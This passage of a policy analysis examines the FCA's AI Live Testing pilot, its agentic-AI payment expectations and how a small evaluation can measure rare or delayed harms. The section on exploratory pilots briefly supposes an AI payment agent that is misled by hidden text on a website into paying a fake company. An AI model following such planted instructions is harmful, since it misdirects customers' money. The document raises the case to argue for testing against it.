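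Customers may use another provider's agent even if their bank offers none, so the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

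The FCA has left firms to decide whether to accept instructions from AI agents. A cautious bank could refuse them while a competitor accepts them, so a customer might find that the same agent can pay bills from one account but not from another. The FCA's expectations give firms a list of problems to solve before launch, which should make it harder for firms to claim later that those problems were unforeseen. But they do not remove the uncertainty over authentication and liability that GoCardless faces in its test.

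The FCA plans to update the page regularly and hold an Agentic Policy Sprint, in which companies and policymakers will examine how agents can fit into financial services. It had recently issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which UK regulators coordinate their work on online services. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

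### The platform of adoption examples

The FCA called the platform it launched on 19 November a "world-first". The FCA says it is meant to help firms identify "emerging trends and opportunities". A small insurer could use it, rather than suppliers' advertising, to see what kinds of AI its competitors have adopted.

Examples of adoption show that a use of AI is possible, but not how often it works. If the platform contained 30 insurers' chatbots, a firm deciding whether to invest would still not know whether they were the successes from 40 attempts or from 300. The October guidance at least includes areas for improvement. The survey by the Bank of England and the FCA is a better guide to how common each use is, since it counts firms whether or not they have an example worth publishing.

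The platform meets repeated requests made in 2025 for the FCA to share successes. Together with the October guidance, it gives the whole sector some of the help that previously went only to participants in the FCA's programmes. Participants can still ask about their own case, while everyone else has to judge how closely a published example resembles their own system.

The guidance is less likely to satisfy respondents who asked how accurate a model must be. The examples add no requirements, so they cannot set a compulsory minimum accuracy, such as 90% or 95%. They also cannot set a binding definition of "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR. An example can show a manager what the FCA regards as sensible, but copying it may not be enough when the technology or the customers are different.

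### Reactions

Reactions from advisers to the industry have concentrated on accountability. Cormac Bradley, senior actuarial director at the consultancy Broadstone, called the October guidance a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass" (*FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Actuarial Post). He wants insurers to set different controls for different uses, and to take particular care where AI informs decisions that could have significant financial consequences for customers. An insurer that applied the same checks to its email-drafting tool and its claims assistant would check the first too much or the second too little. In Compliance Week's *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, Prickett (2026) emphasised consumer outcomes and resilience.

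Consumer groups appear to have said little in public about the October guidance or the agentic AI page. They might object that guidance for regulated firms does not help people who take financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot, and that a disclaimer is a poor substitute for compensation. The Agentic Policy Sprint would be an obvious place to raise these objections, but Business Quarter and Albu both describe it as a meeting of financial firms, technology providers and policymakers, and neither mentions consumer groups as participants.

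## What the evaluation due in early 2027 can show

Besides the October guidance, the FCA has promised a report on whether AI Live Testing met its objectives, which is now due most of a year later than first planned. In April 2025 the FCA proposed to publish it in spring 2026. It expected testing to start in summer 2025 and the pilot to last about 12 months, so the report would have come out before the pilot ended. In September 2025 the FCA promised to publish it at the end of the 12 months. The FCA then delayed it to late in the fourth quarter of 2026 in the revised terms of January 2026, and to the first quarter of 2027 in the April 2026 announcement.

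The FCA said in January that it had extended the pilot because "the actual model testing and evaluation phase can take months". The April announcement gives no reason for the last delay, but the timetable suggests that it was to give firms more time to test. Under the January plan, every firm had to finish early enough for the FCA to write its report before the end of the year. The second cohort can now test until the end of December, which leaves the FCA up to three months to analyse the results.

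### Five measures of success

The 2025 proposal listed five measures that the evaluation might use.

| Proposed measure | Data the FCA would need | Activity or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms that applied and successfully tested AI models | Counts of applications, places and completed tests, and a definition of "successfully" | Activity |
| Types of models | A description of each firm's model | Activity |
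| Their application in financial services | What each firm used the model for, and how many customers it reached | Activity |
| Potential market impact, "if quantifiable" | Prices, sales or lending before and after, and a forecast of wider adoption | Benefit, but mostly a forecast |
| Evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets | Customers' results with the AI application and without it | Benefit |

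The FCA should already hold most of the data on the programme's activity, but these figures could all look good even if no customers were better off.

Even successful tests are hard to count, because a test can succeed by leading a firm to abandon its product. If a lender discovered in its second month that its model misjudged self-employed applicants, and abandoned it, the test would have protected those applicants. But it would count as a failure if the FCA measured success by the number of products launched. The FCA could avoid this by reporting separately how many AI applications firms launched, changed and abandoned.

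Fifteen tests are too small to affect a whole market, so any figure for market impact would be a projection. If a savings tool earned each of 2,000 test customers an extra £40 a year, the measured benefit would be £80,000 a year. Applying the same £40 to 10 million customers gives £400 million, but this assumes that the other customers would use the tool in the same way and that rival firms would not change their products.

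Consumer outcomes are the most important measure and the hardest to collect. A firm could offer its AI tool to a random half of its eligible customers and compare their outcomes with those of the other half. This would be good evidence about the tool but much weaker evidence about AI Live Testing, because the firm might have launched the same tool without the FCA's help.

The January 2026 terms say only that the report will assess whether the pilot has met its objectives. They do not repeat the five measures, so the FCA could still choose different measures after seeing the results.

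According to both the proposal and the terms, whether the programme becomes permanent depends on the overall evaluation and on "industry feedback". Neither document mentions feedback from consumers, and firms that have had tailored help from their regulator have a reason to want more. The FCA will also be judging a programme that it designed and ran.

One argument for continuing the programme, even if the first results are inconclusive, is that it would produce a larger sample. The pilot filled 15 places in 15 months. At that rate, a permanent service would add 60 places in five years, enough for comparisons that are impossible now.

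### Fifteen places and no comparison group

The FCA chose firms that were already close to launch, so many of the 15 applications would probably have gone live anyway. Even a high launch rate, such as 13 of 15, would therefore not measure the programme's effect. To do that, the FCA would need to estimate what would have happened without the programme, and neither the proposal nor the terms provides for a comparison group.

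Unsuccessful applicants could form a comparison group. The FCA turned down 45 of the 52 applications for the first cohort, and it could ask those firms what they did next. It might find, for example, that six of the seven accepted firms launched their AI systems within a year, compared with 27 of the 45 others.

| | Launched | Did not launch | Share launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6 | 1 | 86% |
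| Turned down | 27 | 18 | 60% |

The gap of 26 percentage points could be due to chance. If acceptance made no difference, at least six of the seven accepted firms would still launch about 19% of the time. The FCA also picked firms partly because they were ready to launch, a problem that a larger sample would not remove.

Confidentiality will limit what outsiders can check. The FCA said in 2025 that it would publish its findings subject to limits on confidential or proprietary information, which it has promised not to share without approval. Firms have more reason to give that approval when the results are favourable.

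Removing names would not do much to hide firms' identities in so small a group. GoCardless is the only member known to be testing payments by AI agents, so readers would probably guess that an anonymous case study on the subject was about GoCardless. The FCA could instead combine results from several firms, but an average of loan defaults, false money-laundering alerts and misdirected payments would be meaningless.

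### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose an AI tool serves 3,000 customers during a test and harms none of them. If each customer has the same chance *p* of being harmed, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

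A test that finds no harm in 3,000 cases therefore rules out only harm rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the firm then offered the tool to 2 million customers, the tool could harm nearly 2,000 of them and still be consistent with the test result. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without harm. A busy chatbot might handle that many in a few months, but a lender that caps its test at 2,000 loans would have too few cases.

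The calculation is also optimistic. If the 3,000 cases were conversations with 300 customers who each asked about the same problem ten times, they would be closer to 300 independent cases, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 100. If reviewers noticed only half of all harmful answers, a clean record in 3,000 cases would exclude only rates above about 1 in 500. Combining the cohort's results would not solve the problem, because a clean record for property checks is no evidence about pension suggestions.

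The FCA could make this clear by publishing the number of cases and the highest plausible rate of harm next to any statement that a test found no harm. That would improve on common practice. The Royal Statistical Society (2025), in *RSS response to Financial Conduct Authority proposal for AI live testing*, complained that reports of model performance rarely include uncertainty intervals, which readers often misunderstand. It wrote that informed measurement of risk is "near impossible" without them.

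People who work on AI in finance share some of these worries. On 17 April 2026, researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, held a workshop with the FCA for more than 30 senior people, including some from Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest. *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* (Goel, 2026) reports that, in an anonymous poll at the workshop, participants considered the most underestimated risk to be failures that become visible only in live, connected systems, though other risks came close.

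That answer supports live testing, as does the FCA's own argument in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) that many of the toughest issues emerge only when systems meet real-world behaviour. But the workshop's participants also thought one of the hardest questions to answer credibly was whether monitoring can catch harmful failures in time. They expected banks, regulators and academics to disagree most about what counts as sufficient evidence, so even a careful evaluation may not persuade everyone.

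Invented cases can partly make up for the shortage of rare events, as with money laundering. A panel at the workshop called for more testing of extreme cases, and in 2025 a few respondents had told the FCA that unlikely events with a high impact were hard to test for. By simulating a bank failure, a firm could find out that its savings assistant gives dangerous advice in a panic, but it could not learn how often to expect one.

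### Harms that appear too late

Some harms are common but slow to appear. A borrower with a five-year loan may pay on time for a year before the repayments become unaffordable. Suppose 10% of such borrowers eventually default, but only 1% do so in the first six months. A six-month test of 2,000 loans would record about 20 defaults and miss the other 180. If the AI model had approved many people who could keep up repayments for only a year, its early results might look the same as a better model's.

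A six-month test is also unlikely to include both an economic upturn and a downturn. In its lending example, the FCA suggested measuring default rates in both.

The harm from a pension mistake can take decades to appear. Suppose an AI tool leads a saver with £50,000 to choose a fund that charges half a percentage point more a year than an equally good alternative. After six months the mistake has cost about £125, which the saver may not notice amid normal market movements. After 25 years, if the cheaper fund grows at 5% a year and the more expensive one at 4.5%, the saver has about £19,000 less.

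A tester could find this mistake without waiting 25 years, because the charges are known from the start. Early signs such as these charges or a borrower's missed first payment are the best evidence most of the tests can produce. They are less useful when nobody yet knows which early signs to look for, as is more likely with a new kind of application.

Following customers for longer would help. Some respondents in 2025 wanted monitoring to continue well after launch, but the 2026 terms provide for no follow-up after the pilot ends. A second report in 2028 could cover a full year of defaults after the tests, though some firms will have changed their models by then.

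### What happened to firms in the Regulatory Sandbox

Economists have studied the FCA's older Regulatory Sandbox with larger samples and better comparisons than the AI pilot allows. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined whether admission helped financial technology firms raise money. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019, and the funding data ran from 2014 to mid-2019.

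The researchers compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA eventually accepted both groups, so differences between them are less likely to reflect the quality of the firms it chose. Firms raised 14% to 15% more capital over the two years after entry, or about $700,000 on average, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The researchers also matched participants by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender with similar firms that never entered, and found an increase of 15.1%.

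Most of the effect came in the first two quarters after entry. After a year it was small and no longer statistically significant. Cornelli and colleagues interpret the early jump as a sign that investors treated admission as a mark of quality. The regulator's advice seems to have mattered too, since firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that participants were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

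Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, were less convinced that participants benefited. They matched each start-up in the sandbox with another in the same industry founded in the same year. Sandbox firms did better than their matches, but no better after taking part than before. This suggests that the FCA was good at picking promising firms, but does not show that it made them more successful.

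The two results can be reconciled. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 matched pairs for fundraising, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also looked at up to three years after entry, and a six-month boost would be hard to see in an average over that period.

Hellmann and colleagues found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry and other existing firms raised more money. They suggest that rivals may learn from what the regulator has accepted. If AI Live Testing works the same way, much of its benefit will go to firms outside the two cohorts, and an evaluation that covers only participants will miss it.

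The findings on fundraising apply less well to the AI pilot. Barclays does not need a place in an FCA programme to attract investors, though a small company such as Coadjute might gain from one. Admission is valuable as a mark of quality, but the Royal Statistical Society warned in 2025 that organisations might treat participation as approval despite any disclaimers. The investor that publicised Homeprotect's selection came close to doing so.

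Neither study measured whether consumers were better off. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too soon to evaluate the sandbox's effects on consumers or financial stability. The FCA required applicants to have safeguards and to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit UK consumers, but these entry conditions applied to firms' plans and can't show how their customers fared. A study of consumer protection would need to compare complaints, losses and prices at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox over several years.

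Organisations most often quote figures about the firms. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) reports that 90% of firms that completed testing in the sandbox's first cohort were continuing towards a wider launch. That percentage excludes firms that dropped out, and progress towards a launch doesn't show that a product is good for customers.

In November 2026 the FCA (2026) reported preliminary research showing that around 71% of firms that had taken part in the Regulatory Sandbox were still active that September. About 70% of applications come from firms no more than two years old, and many young firms fail, so 71% may be a good result, but it is hard to be sure without the survival rate of similar firms outside the sandbox. The figure presumably also includes recent entrants, which have had little time to fail. The FCA is still investigating whether the firms' original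 products have continued to operate. That would be a more useful measure for the AI pilot too, because Lloyds and UBS will almost certainly exist in 2030 whether or not their AI tools were good.

### From a year to three months

In April 2026, Rusu said firms had reported that the AI Lab helped them cut development from a year to three months. This is the FCA's most striking claim for its AI services, and it is plausible for a start-up that suddenly gets powerful computers and ready-made data.

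Rusu made the claim right after describing the computing power and synthetic data that the AI Lab offers, which come mainly from the Supercharged Sandbox. The claim therefore provides little evidence about AI Live Testing, which firms join at a later stage of development.

The claim also depends on how many firms it covers. Suppose ten firms would each have needed 12 months without help, but with help two finish in three months and the other eight still take 12. The two fast firms can truthfully report a 75% cut, but the average falls only to 10.2 months, a cut of 15%.

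Firms may also have based their original estimate of a year on an older project. AI coding tools have improved quickly, so a product built in 2026 would probably have taken less time than a similar one in 2024 even without the AI Lab. To test the claim, the FCA could ask every new participant for its expected launch date on entry, record the actual date, and do the same for applicants it turned down. It should also record what firms did with the time they saved, since a firm can finish sooner by skipping checks.

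### What an exploratory pilot can establish

The FCA can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that it never claimed the pilot would meet the standards of a clinical trial. From the start, it has described the pilot as exploratory, with the aim of developing a shared understanding of the risks and of ways to evaluate AI. The Royal Statistical Society supported that aim.

A small exploratory study can prove that a particular failure or success is possible, because one case is enough. If an agent in the GoCardless test paid a fake company because of hidden text on a website, every bank considering such agents would need to know, even if it happened only once in 10,000 payments. One success could also prove that an agent's payment can be authenticated under the existing rules.

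The pilot can also compare testing methods. Suppose six firms run both an ordinary accuracy test and a stress test, and the stress test finds serious faults in four systems that had passed the accuracy test. Six firms are too few to estimate how common such faults are across the industry, but the result would be a good reason for other firms to run stress tests. Knowing how long each test took and what it cost would help those firms plan their own.

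Worked examples in the evaluation would help with problems that are now mostly discussed in general terms. Nassr and Mueller write in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* (2026) that many organisations struggle to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, or to decide what level of fairness is adequate. The evaluation could describe how one firm divided decisions between staff and software, how often staff overruled the software, and how often they were right to do so. Another firm could adapt that arrangement, though its results might differ.

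Even in an exploratory pilot, the FCA would need a comparison to claim that AI Live Testing made launches faster or improved outcomes for consumers. It could still justify a permanent programme on more modest grounds. The technical partner's contract was estimated at only £375,000, so finding a few serious faults before they reached millions of customers might be worth the money.
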